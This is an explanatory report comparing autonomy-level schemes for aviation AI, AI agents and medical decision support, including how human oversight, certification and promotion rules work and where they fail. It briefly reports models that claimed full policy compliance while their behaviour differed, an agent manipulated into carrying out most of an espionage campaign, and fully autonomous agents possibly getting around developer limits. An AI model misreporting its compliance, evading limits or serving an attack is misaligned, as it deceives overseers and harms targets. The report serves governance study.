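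The boundary between 1B and 2A is unclear. In one passage, EASA says the human carries out every action at Level 1. In another, it allows automatic action at Level 1 and says that such automation is irrelevant to the classification. It also places systems that automatically carry out a human's decision at 2A. A tool that transmits a turn instruction after the controller clicks "accept" could therefore be 1B or 2A. Because EASA tells developers to assume the higher level when in doubt, the tool would be classified as 2A.

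Level 2A also covers both a system that waits for the human's decision and one that goes ahead unless the human intervenes, such as a system that continues a landing when the pilot could still go around. The purchasing assistant's buyer would want to keep the two separate. EASA says the human has full authority in both cases. Yet it defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, and the landing system does that whenever the pilot does nothing.

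### One level for the whole system

An EASA level doesn't change during a flight. If a system's functions fall at several levels, the highest level applies to the whole system, even if the system rarely uses the function at that level. Only functions that involve machine learning count toward the level.

The Defense Science Board objected that a single level describes most of a mission inaccurately. This objection matters less for EASA's levels, because EASA uses the level to choose the evidence a developer needs, and that evidence has to cover the most demanding thing the system can do. A pilot still needs a separate indication of what the system is doing at any moment.

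One example is a Boeing research project on automatic taxiing, which EASA (2025) put on the agenda of a research day. The system uses cameras to find the taxiway's centreline and any obstacles. It would be level 1A if it only displayed them, but it is level 2A because it also manages how the aircraft avoids the obstacles.

### Level and criticality together

EASA rates how dangerous a failure would be separately from the AI level, using aviation's existing assurance levels. For aircraft, these run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. Even a 1A display can be safety-critical if pilots rely on it to find the runway.

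The two ratings together determine which of EASA's objectives a developer must meet. In simplified form, if l is the AI level and c the criticality, the compulsory objectives are

O(l, c) = {o : l ≥ l₀(o) and c ≥ c₀(o)}

where l₀(o) and c₀(o) are the lowest level and the lowest criticality at which objective o applies. A 1A system with serious failure effects and a 2A system with minor ones may each have objectives that the other escapes, so neither is simply the more heavily regulated. At higher criticality, some objectives also need an independent check.

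Many of the assurance objectives concern data. The developer has to define the conditions in which the model will work, collect data that represents them, and keep the test data separate from the training data. The developer must also show that the model performs well on unfamiliar inputs and in adverse conditions. For more critical systems, EASA also wants inputs monitored in service. Issue 2 covers only models that stay frozen after approval, not systems that keep learning in service.

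Explanations for the user become necessary at 1B. EASA expects the pilot or controller to be able to use the explanation to judge whether the advice is appropriate. A system that lowers the landing gear should notify the crew beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may have to wait until afterwards.

The human-factors objectives increase most at Level 2B. A virtual co-pilot should be able to identify a poor plan, argue for a better one, accept a refusal and alert the pilot to a bad decision made under time pressure. EASA concedes that current technology may not meet some of its objectives. It wants developers to assess whether a system will erode its users' skills and, if so, to plan training.

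For now, EASA also limits how critical the machine-learning parts of aircraft systems can be. It will accept them at assurance level C or D if the model learned from labelled examples, but only at D if it learned from unlabelled data. EASA plans to revisit these limits as experience accumulates, so it is permitting the technology as a whole in stages. It has not said how much experience would be enough.

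### Classifying a runway detector

EASA used a camera system developed by the Swiss company Daedalean as a worked example. The system helps pilots of light aircraft land in clear daytime weather. A neural network finds the runway in the image and estimates its shape, and ordinary software then calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The pilot sees the result on a display and flies the landing.

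1. The user is the pilot, and the task is to land on a hard-surface runway.
2. The system analyses information and takes no action, so it is Level 1.
3. EASA finds that it gives the pilot no suggestion for a decision, so it is 1A.
4. A failure could contribute to a "hazardous" condition, the second most severe category.
5. The developer takes the objectives for 1A at the matching assurance level.

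The third step is debatable because the system's listed functions include signalling when a landing should be aborted, which sounds like a suggestion. EASA may have disregarded this function because it runs in ordinary software, but the pilot would see advice to abort whichever software produced it. EASA's rule for doubtful cases points to 1B, and the developer would then have to explain the signal to the pilot.

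The fourth step shows why a system at a low level can still be hard to approve. In a large airliner, a hazardous failure normally requires assurance level B, which EASA does not yet accept for machine learning. The rules for small aircraft are more lenient, so regulators might approve the detector for a light aircraft but not for an airliner.

Even if the neural network stayed the same, connecting the detector to an autopilot would probably raise it to Level 2 or higher, according to EASA, and could make its failures more severe.

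### Guidance, drafts and rules in force

EASA has published a lot about AI, but its AI-specific documents were still guidance or drafts in September 2026.

| Document | Date | What it covers | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2 | Published, not binding |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General requirements for Levels 1 and 2 | Draft rules |
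| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Adds Level 3 | Draft guidance |
| Second proposed amendment | Planned for 2026 | Applies the general requirements to each area of aviation | Not listed among EASA's publications |

The 2025 proposal is the first step towards binding rules. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency gave the industry three months to comment. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal creates new, technology-neutral requirements instead of adapting existing regulations. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that the second amendment would connect these general requirements to the rules for each area of aviation.

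Issue 3 covers systems whose human user is remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

The scheme now also includes a lower level. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes a Level 0 for AI that processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision.

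EASA can certify an AI system before the new rules take effect. When an aircraft has a feature that existing rules don't cover, the agency can write special conditions for that project. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that it was already using its concept papers in this way. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said in October 2024 that the framework would allow certification of a Level 1 system in 2025.

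That certification is unconfirmed. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the agency's guidance, research and draft rules, but no certified system. A first approval would have belonged on that list, so there probably hadn't been one. Level 1 has reached certification projects, while Level 3 exists only in documents.

### The pilots' objection to a virtual co-pilot

One of EASA's examples of a 2B system is a virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with a single human pilot. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, has campaigned against flying airliners with fewer than two pilots at the controls. It argues that a second pilot catches errors, shares the work in an emergency and can take over if the other is incapacitated.

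EASA largely accepted the safety argument for current aircraft. It had commissioned a study of flights on which one pilot would stay at the controls during cruise while the other rested. The study concluded in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. It left open whether a more capable cockpit could change that conclusion.

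Under EASA's levels, a 2B system needs a human who can intervene in every action. If the only pilot in that cockpit loses consciousness, the virtual co-pilot has to fly without one, which is Level 3. Because the highest capability sets the level, a virtual co-pilot that can do this is a Level 3 system from the start. If it can't, the aircraft needs something else that can, such as an airliner-grade version of Garmin's Autoland.

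### The American approach

The FAA published its own roadmap for AI safety in 2024, but it doesn't define levels. Its main distinction is between "learned" AI, which stays fixed once training ends, and "learning" AI, which changes in service. The FAA plans to begin with lower-risk uses and gain experience before moving to more critical ones, much as EASA does with its limit on criticality.

The two agencies differ more in how they describe the machine. In its roadmap, the FAA warns against personifying AI and treats it as a tool for which people are responsible, which is close to Shneiderman's view. EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", but it too avoids saying that a machine has situation awareness and prefers the term "situation representation".

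EASA's approach is probably more useful to a company designing a cockpit assistant, because the company can tell in advance which changes will bring new duties. The FAA's approach avoids arguments over whether a click makes a tool Level 1B or 2A, but developers have to find out on each project how much the pilot's role matters.

### Trials of advice to pilots and controllers

The FAA described flight tests of the Daedalean detector in a 2022 report. The testers compared the detector's output with satellite positioning and, where available, the airport's radio guidance. They tested only the display. The report discussed connecting the detector to the autopilot, but nobody flew that setup, so the tests can't show how pilots would supervise the detector at a higher level.

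Older simulator studies with controllers used conventional automation or simulated advice, but they are relevant to EASA's boundaries between levels. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman found in 2005 that a reliable conflict-detection aid helped controllers, but when the aid missed a conflict, they were less likely to spot it than when they worked without the aid. Such an aid would be 1A if it used machine learning. EASA expects 1A systems to have no impact on how people work, so it sees no need for new human-factors guidance for them. That expectation seems too optimistic for any tool that people come to rely on for warnings.

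Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn studied 1B-type advice with 16 controllers. The advice was presented as automated, but it was sometimes a replay of the controller's own earlier solution to a traffic conflict and sometimes a colleague's different solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean only that the advice matches the user's habits, and a regulator shouldn't treat it as evidence that the advice is good or that the user is checking it.

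None of these studies gave controllers the same adviser at two levels of authority, and the experiment with en route controllers in the 2014 meta-analysis did not use a machine-learning adviser. A direct test of EASA's scheme in a simulator would be fairly cheap. Half the controllers could approve each turn before the tool sent it, while the other half had ten seconds to veto it. The researchers would plant some bad turns and count how many each group let through. EASA currently places both arrangements at 2A, and a large difference between the groups would be a good reason to separate them.

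## Autonomy levels proposed for AI agents

EASA needs levels to decide what evidence a developer must supply. No regulator yet certifies AI agents in general, so researchers and companies have proposed most of the levels for them. Some of these schemes grade how capable an agent is, while others grade what part its user plays or how much its owner allows it to do.

### Levels tied to capability

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence, based on the range of tasks a system could do and how well it did them compared with skilled adults. They added a scale of autonomy that ran from AI as a tool to AI as an agent. More capable systems made the higher steps on this scale possible, but people could still choose a lower one.

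*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives autonomy its own scale, adapted from SAE's driving levels. At A.0, the system can act only as its human principal dictates. At A.2, the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3, the agent does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical decisions. At A.5, it does everything without oversight.

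The adaptation blurs the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 4 car must perform its own fallback, whereas an A.4 agent handles everything in certain circumstances and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold, which is closer to Level 3. A company that equated A.4 with Level 4 might assume that the agent could stop safely by itself, which the definition doesn't require.

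Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade an agent's efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks. They give the same autonomy rating, A.3, to DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to software tools. But AlphaGo can affect only a game, so they rate its efficacy E.1, compared with E.3 for Claude and E.4 for a Waymo car.

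Their efficacy table amounts to a simple sum. Let i be the agent's impact within its environment, from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive). Let j be 1 for a simulation, 2 where the agent affects the world only through people, and 3 for the physical world. Then

E = i + j − 1

except that an agent that can only observe scores 0 anywhere. The sum treats every step on either scale as equal, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights may need adjusting. The purchasing assistant has no obvious place on it, because it pays suppliers without going through a person or touching a physical object.

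### One request, five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. In their example, an agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and a user asks it how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and request stay the same at every level.

| Level | User's role | What happens to the request | How the user keeps control |
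|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports | Directs every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work, with the agent reading reports while the user analyses data | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks which literature to explore further | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
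| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs a password or approval | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Can read the log and shut the agent off |

When writing the report, a level 3 agent asks the user what she wants from it, while a level 4 agent proposes a casual document in bullet points and asks her to confirm. Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, but warn that a disengaged user may approve anything. They think level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise.

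Stating the user's role could be useful even without regulation. *Defining AI Agents* cites a 2026 study in which people were unsure of their part when working with an agent, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. But the role doesn't show how much is at stake. If the user can only watch a purchasing assistant or switch it off, the assistant is at level 5 whether it can spend up to $500 on its own or empty the company's bank account.

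### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit organisation, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, to show that the agent operates at that level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own tests.

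Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their agents to the certified one. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents would be hard to steer or audit.

For the tests, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a threshold T, a human or another AI system gives it the kind of help that a level 4 user would give, then the kind a level 3 user would give, and so on until it passes. If s(l) is the success rate with the help that fits level l, then

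agent's level = max{l : s(l) ≥ T}

This test mostly measures how much help an agent needs, but the certificate should limit what the agent does without asking. That mismatch can be dangerous. Suppose a purchasing assistant never consults its buyer and gets 40% of its orders wrong. It would fail the early rounds and might pass only once the buyer did the planning, so it would be rated level 1 or 2 even though it would still act alone in use. A certifier could instead count how often an agent took a consequential step without the consent its level required.

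Feng and colleagues present the certificates and the test as early ideas, and report no trial of either.

### Permission that an agent earns

Zheng and colleagues' Allowed Autonomy Levels grade how much autonomy an organisation permits an agent, up to the limit of the agent's capability. The five levels' nicknames describe the human's part: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". Up to A3, a human supervises the work. At A4, she sets the goals and constraints beforehand, so a failure is more likely to come from a badly written goal than from a step she overlooked. The two lowest levels are in an odd order, because an A1 agent may carry out a small task on request, while an A2 agent may only advise.

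Zheng and colleagues rate an application as a whole because several agents with modest capabilities can together form a capable application. In ExxonMobil's drilling-data system, each component agent rates C3 for capability, but together they rate C4. ExxonMobil keeps the system at A3. The company could also run it at A2, with humans making every repair the system recommends, and switch between the two levels as its confidence changed.

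Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Weber and Taneja give a numerical rule in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) for when an agent has earned more autonomy. They grade each skill separately, so a purchasing assistant might reorder paper by itself while a human still approves its contracts.

| Tier | What the agent does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observes and produces nothing | Works as usual |
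| L0 | Writes drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| L1 | Prepares output for use | Approves it before it takes effect |
| L2 | Acts alone under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

A human can move the agent from Pre-L0 to L0 after a period of observation. Later promotions depend on the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a batch that a human had to correct. If t is the current batch, a skill moves up one tier only when:

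1. ρ(t) < ρ(t − 3), so the agent needs fewer corrections than it did three batches earlier.
2. ρ(t) ≤ τ, where τ is a fixed limit.
3. Enough outputs in the batch pass an automatic quality score, if the organisation has a validated one.
4. A human authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The system automatically moves a skill to a lower tier if the correction rate rises above a separate limit or if the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. To regain its previous tier, the skill must meet all the conditions again, including a new authorisation.

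If τ is 4% and the purchasing assistant places orders in batches of 50, its buyer might correct nine orders in the first batch, then six, four and two in the next three. The correction rate has then fallen from 18% to 4%, and she may promote the assistant. But an assistant that needed no corrections in any batch could never pass the first condition, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. Changing the condition to "no worse than before" would fix this.

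Weak agents can also pass when batches are small. An assistant whose orders need correcting 8% of the time has about a 23% chance of needing two or fewer corrections in a batch of 50, and it gets another chance with every batch.

Careless reviewing is a bigger problem. If e is the share of outputs that contain errors and c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, the rule sees only

ρ = e × c

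A buyer who catches half the errors of an assistant that errs 8% of the time will record a correction rate of 4%. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this undercount and recommend periodic tests with planted errors. The problem could get worse at L2, where the human steps in only for exceptions. The correction rate may then fall because nobody is checking, and the automatic demotion would not trigger. An organisation would need to keep reviewing a random sample of outputs after promotion.

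Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot that tested the quality of the agent's writing, using 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and a second language model as the judge. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when the agent had material describing a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the prompts moved to a new topic, and recovered when the software changed how it produced answers. They reported no confidence intervals. The promotion rule remains untested because the pilot included no promotions or demotions.

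### When the model is replaced

Weber and Taneja's promotion rule has no condition on which model produced the outputs. An agent could therefore reach L2 with one model and keep it after switching to another, unless its owner added a rule to prevent this.

Some evidence suggests that this would be a mistake. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) loaded the same persona, memory and rules onto three openly available models and ran 5,760 compliance tests across 12 regulated fields. Some swaps between models changed the agent's behaviour significantly, while others did not. The shared material greatly improved compliance in one model and made almost no difference to the other two. All three models reported full compliance with the policy, so an owner could not have found the difference by asking them.

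*The Moving Target* (2026) audited eight transitions between releases of open-source chat models. It concludes that nobody should assume a trust score still holds for a later release without measuring it again. The audit is a case study without significance tests, so it better supports measuring again as a precaution than any estimate of how often scores change.

Several proposals would make owners check again:

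- Feng and colleagues would void a certificate when the model, tools or surroundings change, with a faster renewal for minor updates.
- *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend the agent as soon as its provider releases a new version, and reinstate it only after it passes validation. Agents in the top two tiers could get no waiver.
- *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with industrial plants, recommends fixing the model's version and replaying recorded faults after every update. The new version passes if a separate checker accepts its actions, even if its wording differs from the old one's.

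Replaying old cases probably provides the most evidence for the effort. If a new model makes no serious mistakes on 300 representative past orders, the company can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the model's rate of serious mistakes on such orders is below about 1%. The replay takes hours, while the original record took months to build. It can't show how the model would handle a new kind of fraud, or a supplier who replies differently because the agent wrote something different. The company could therefore move the agent back one tier during the replay and for a short period afterwards. Full suspension is safer, but it gives companies a reason to delay updates, including those that fix security faults.

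This is harder with agents that learn while in use, because there may be no release date to trigger a check. Shajari would not assume that an agent keeps its authority after such a change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly calls for a new assessment when later versions inherit or combine earlier changes. To keep a track record useful, an owner may have to keep the agent unchanged between assessments, as EASA's current guidance requires for machine learning in aircraft.

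### Measuring a level or declaring it

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried to measure autonomy by reading an agent's code without running it. This method costs little and can't cause an accident. Three raters scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions the application can take, its environment, how its agents interact, how it involves humans, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

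Eight of the ten received the higher rating for actions, usually because they could run code. Seven received the higher rating for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user.

The raters' agreement can be measured with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The overall figure was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial.

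| Attribute | κ |
|---|---|
| Interaction between agents | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Visibility | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

Raters agreed least on actions, which probably matter most for harm. Developers can add their own tools or use a second framework, so a rater who reads only the AutoGen settings may miss what the agent can do.

The settings can also mislead about how much a person is involved. One setting makes an agent seek human input after every step, but if the developer has supplied an automatic reply, the agent continues after a delay when nobody answers, as the purchasing assistant does under the veto rule. An application can also consult its user through one agent while several others work without her input.

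Other schemes rely on an assessor to declare the agent's level. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) ask the assessor to pick one of Feng and colleagues' five levels. They combine it with 12 risk scores from 1 to 3, for matters such as whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. Level 5 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, and so does a 3 on any single score. This is sensible, because an agent with eleven 1s and one 3 would look harmless if judged by its average score of 1.17. But choosing a level doesn't show that the agent behaves as the assessor thinks.

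A declared level also has no effect on people who ignore it. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's coding agent, Claude Code, into carrying out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign on its own, against about 30 targets.

Outsiders could check a developer's declaration by combining code inspection with testing, since each could cover part of what the other misses. The code shows which actions an agent could take without consent, and the test logs show which of those actions it took.

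### Governments and standards bodies

Singapore's framework for agentic AI comes closest to an official scale. It describes four arrangements, from an agent that proposes while a human does the work to an agent that does the work while a human observes. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides which arrangement suits which task.

The EU AI Act has no numbered levels, but it recognises that systems vary in autonomy, which it describes as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" (quoted in Cihon et al.). Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. These duties had not started to apply by late 2026.

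The Act's general definition of an AI system covers agents, and an agent that screened job applicants would count as high-risk just as other screening software does. Liu and colleagues' view that the Act fails to consider agents because it predates their spread is therefore too strong. However, the Act doesn't specify how much oversight a company needs for a particular degree of autonomy.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined levels of autonomy for unmanned systems in 2005, based on the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and how little the system depended on humans. Its newer work on AI agents, which began in early 2026, focuses more on security, identity and making agents from different companies work together than on levels of autonomy. American bank supervisors have done less. According to Liu and colleagues,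 their guidance on model risk explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

### The case against the top level

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build agents at the top level of their own five-level scale, which grades how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it picks tools; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code.

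"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that the risks grow as people cede control, because errors compound over many steps and nobody checks each one. At the first four levels, the developer decides which code the agent can run and can, for example, block contact with outsiders. A fully autonomous agent writes its own code and might get around a limit in a way the developer did not foresee. The paper reviews research and products against 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, and finds no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify this risk.

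One cautionary example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Crews prepared for war until people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could make up for human error, or that artificial general intelligence would need it and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over a general intelligence. Feng and colleagues argue more narrowly that their level 5 may be justified in a sealed environment, or where the material is so complex that a human would introduce more errors than they corrected. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter and would accept full autonomy only if the agent's effects are wholly contained, its goals are reliably aligned with human ones and its capabilities are significantly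 limited.

Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of the top level. The definitions give the following ratings to the petty-cash assistant, which places orders of up to $500 on its own, and to a coding agent that asks its user before it runs each new script.

| Scheme | Petty-cash assistant | Coding agent that asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 5 of 5 | Level 4 or lower |
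| Mitchell and colleagues | Fourth of five | Fifth of five |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.4 | A.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A4 | A3 |

Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts the coding agent at the highest level, even though its user approves every script. Their text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a coding agent confined to a sealed test environment is not fully autonomous, and their position is much easier to accept.

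Mitchell and colleagues prefer agents that leave people some control, but that control can be weak in practice. Evidence from driving suggests that people who supervise a mostly reliable machine stop watching it closely, so ruling out the top level doesn't make the level below it safe. They also call for new ways to verify that an agent cannot override the limits people set. Such verification would help at every level, including those where a human is supposed to be watching.

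## Graduated decision support in medicine

Few of the level schemes for AI agents have been tried, but clinics have already used restricted AI on real patients. Medicine also has its own five-level scheme, which Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak proposed in 2020 because regulators had been sorting medical AI into only two groups, assistive and autonomous. According to *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary from Harvard's programme on AI in medicine, the levels should inform both regulation and clinical evaluation. Bitterman and colleagues illustrated them with a mammogram.

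| Level | Name | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data presentation | Highlights suspicious areas | Interprets the scan |
| 2 | Clinical decision support | Gives a risk score | Interprets the score and decides |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Recommends for or against a biopsy | Is available as a backup |
| 4 | High automation | The same, for certain patients or settings | Provides no backup |
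| 5 | Full automation | The same, for all patients and settings | Provides no backup |

The scheme closely resembles SAE's driving levels and, like them, combines authority and scope in one number. Going from Level 3 to Level 4 removes the backup clinician, while going from Level 4 to Level 5 only adds patients and settings. Bitterman and colleagues put liability on the clinician at Levels 1 and 2 and on the developer at Levels 4 and 5. At Level 3 it depends on the case, which is reasonable because an "available" clinician might read every result or only answer the phone.

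### Advice that a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't use these levels. It asks whether software is a medical device, which the maker usually may not sell without the agency's permission. A 2016 law exempts some decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in early January and replaced later that month, explains who qualifies. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

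1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on it.

The FDA used to exempt software from its device rules only if the software offered a list of treatments. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency now won't enforce those rules on software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other criteria. This in effect extends the exemption from level 3 to level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

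The FDA remains strict about urgent decisions. National Law Review reports that the agency considers time pressure and the software's level of automation when it judges whether a professional can review the advice. Software that recommends a drug for a patient in shock might count as a device even if it displays all its reasoning, because the clinician has no time to read it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical.

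Advice meets the independent-review criterion if a clinician could check it, whether or not she does. People over-rely on good automation in medicine too. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists could see the whole scan each time, yet they classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong.

The exemption is also limited to advice for professionals. Covington notes that the guidance does not address software for patients, a category that includes two of the four designs below.

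| Design | Main restriction | Compared with | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy screening | Scope: one disease, in one group of patients | Expert grading of the same eyes | In use since 2018 |
| MASAI mammography | Role: the AI sorts scans, and radiologists decide whom to recall | Two radiologists without AI | Tested in a randomised trial |
| Guardrailed AMIE | Authority: a physician must approve all individual advice | Human clinicians under the same restriction | Tested on actors |
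| Utah prescription renewal | Scope and authority: listed drugs, with physician approval at first | The opinions of reviewing physicians | In use as a pilot |

None of these four studies tested the same AI system at two degrees of autonomy, so they can show that an arrangement worked, but not that a stricter one would have been safer or a looser one just as good.

### Retinopathy: full authority over one question

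Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to screen for it without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes. If the pictures are good enough, the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or having another test in 12 months.

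The FDA allowed IDx-DR to look only for diabetic retinopathy that is more than mild, in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinics had to use a particular camera. Within those limits, the software is allowed to give a result that no doctor has reviewed. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous medical AI partly by the fact that its creator assumes medical liability. Michael Abramoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, so he was also committing his own company to that liability.

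The company tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites, and 819 of them had analysable results. Specialists at a reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes.

| | Software found disease | Software found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, according to the specialists | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No disease, according to the specialists | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The software caught 87% of the retinopathy cases and correctly cleared 90% of the people without the disease. Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 (about 4%) had the disease. Most of them could probably wait a year without losing sight, since retinopathy tends to progress slowly. This makes it a good disease for a system that works alone, unlike heart attacks, where a missed case would be more dangerous.

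The trial had no control group, so it measured accuracy but not whether patients did better. A later trial, led by Risa Wolf at Johns Hopkins, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI test during a clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye exam, compared with only 22% of the referral group.

That is a very large difference, but it may be due more to convenience than to autonomy. A clinic could also take the photographs during the visit and send them to a human grader. A third group screened this way would have shown how much patients gained from letting the software decide alone. Presumably, patients in that group would have waited longer for their results, and some would never have come back for them.

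### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues tested whether AI could identify which scans needed two readers. In their trial, MASAI, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading.

The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans. It could assign a scan to a single reader without human approval, but it could not clear a woman or recall her for more tests.

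| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The workload fell by 44%, roughly what the design implies. If a share h of scans gets a second reading, radiologists do 1 + h readings per scan instead of 2, a saving of

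(1 − h) / 2

Sending only scans with a score of 10 to two radiologists saves 45% of readings when a tenth of scans get that score. A more cautious health service could also send scores 8 and 9 to two radiologists and, if scores are evenly spread, still save 35%. MASAI tested only one threshold, so it can't show whether the extra readings would find enough cancers to be worth the work.

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, but this isn't necessarily a benefit, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and these are the most likely to be harmless. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, are a better measure of what the radiologists missed.

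Those results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that the AI arrangement would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that test. The trial is good evidence that Swedish radiologists using AI can cut their readings to little more than half without missing many more cancers. AI may also have reduced interval cancers, but the trial doesn't establish that.

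However, Lång and colleagues changed two things at once. They removed the second reader from most scans and gave the remaining reader a risk score and, on some scans, the AI's marks. The marks may have helped readers find the additional cancers, while removing the second reader may have caused a few to be missed. A group with two radiologists who both had the AI's help would have separated these effects. The trial also used one AI product in one country, with mostly experienced readers.

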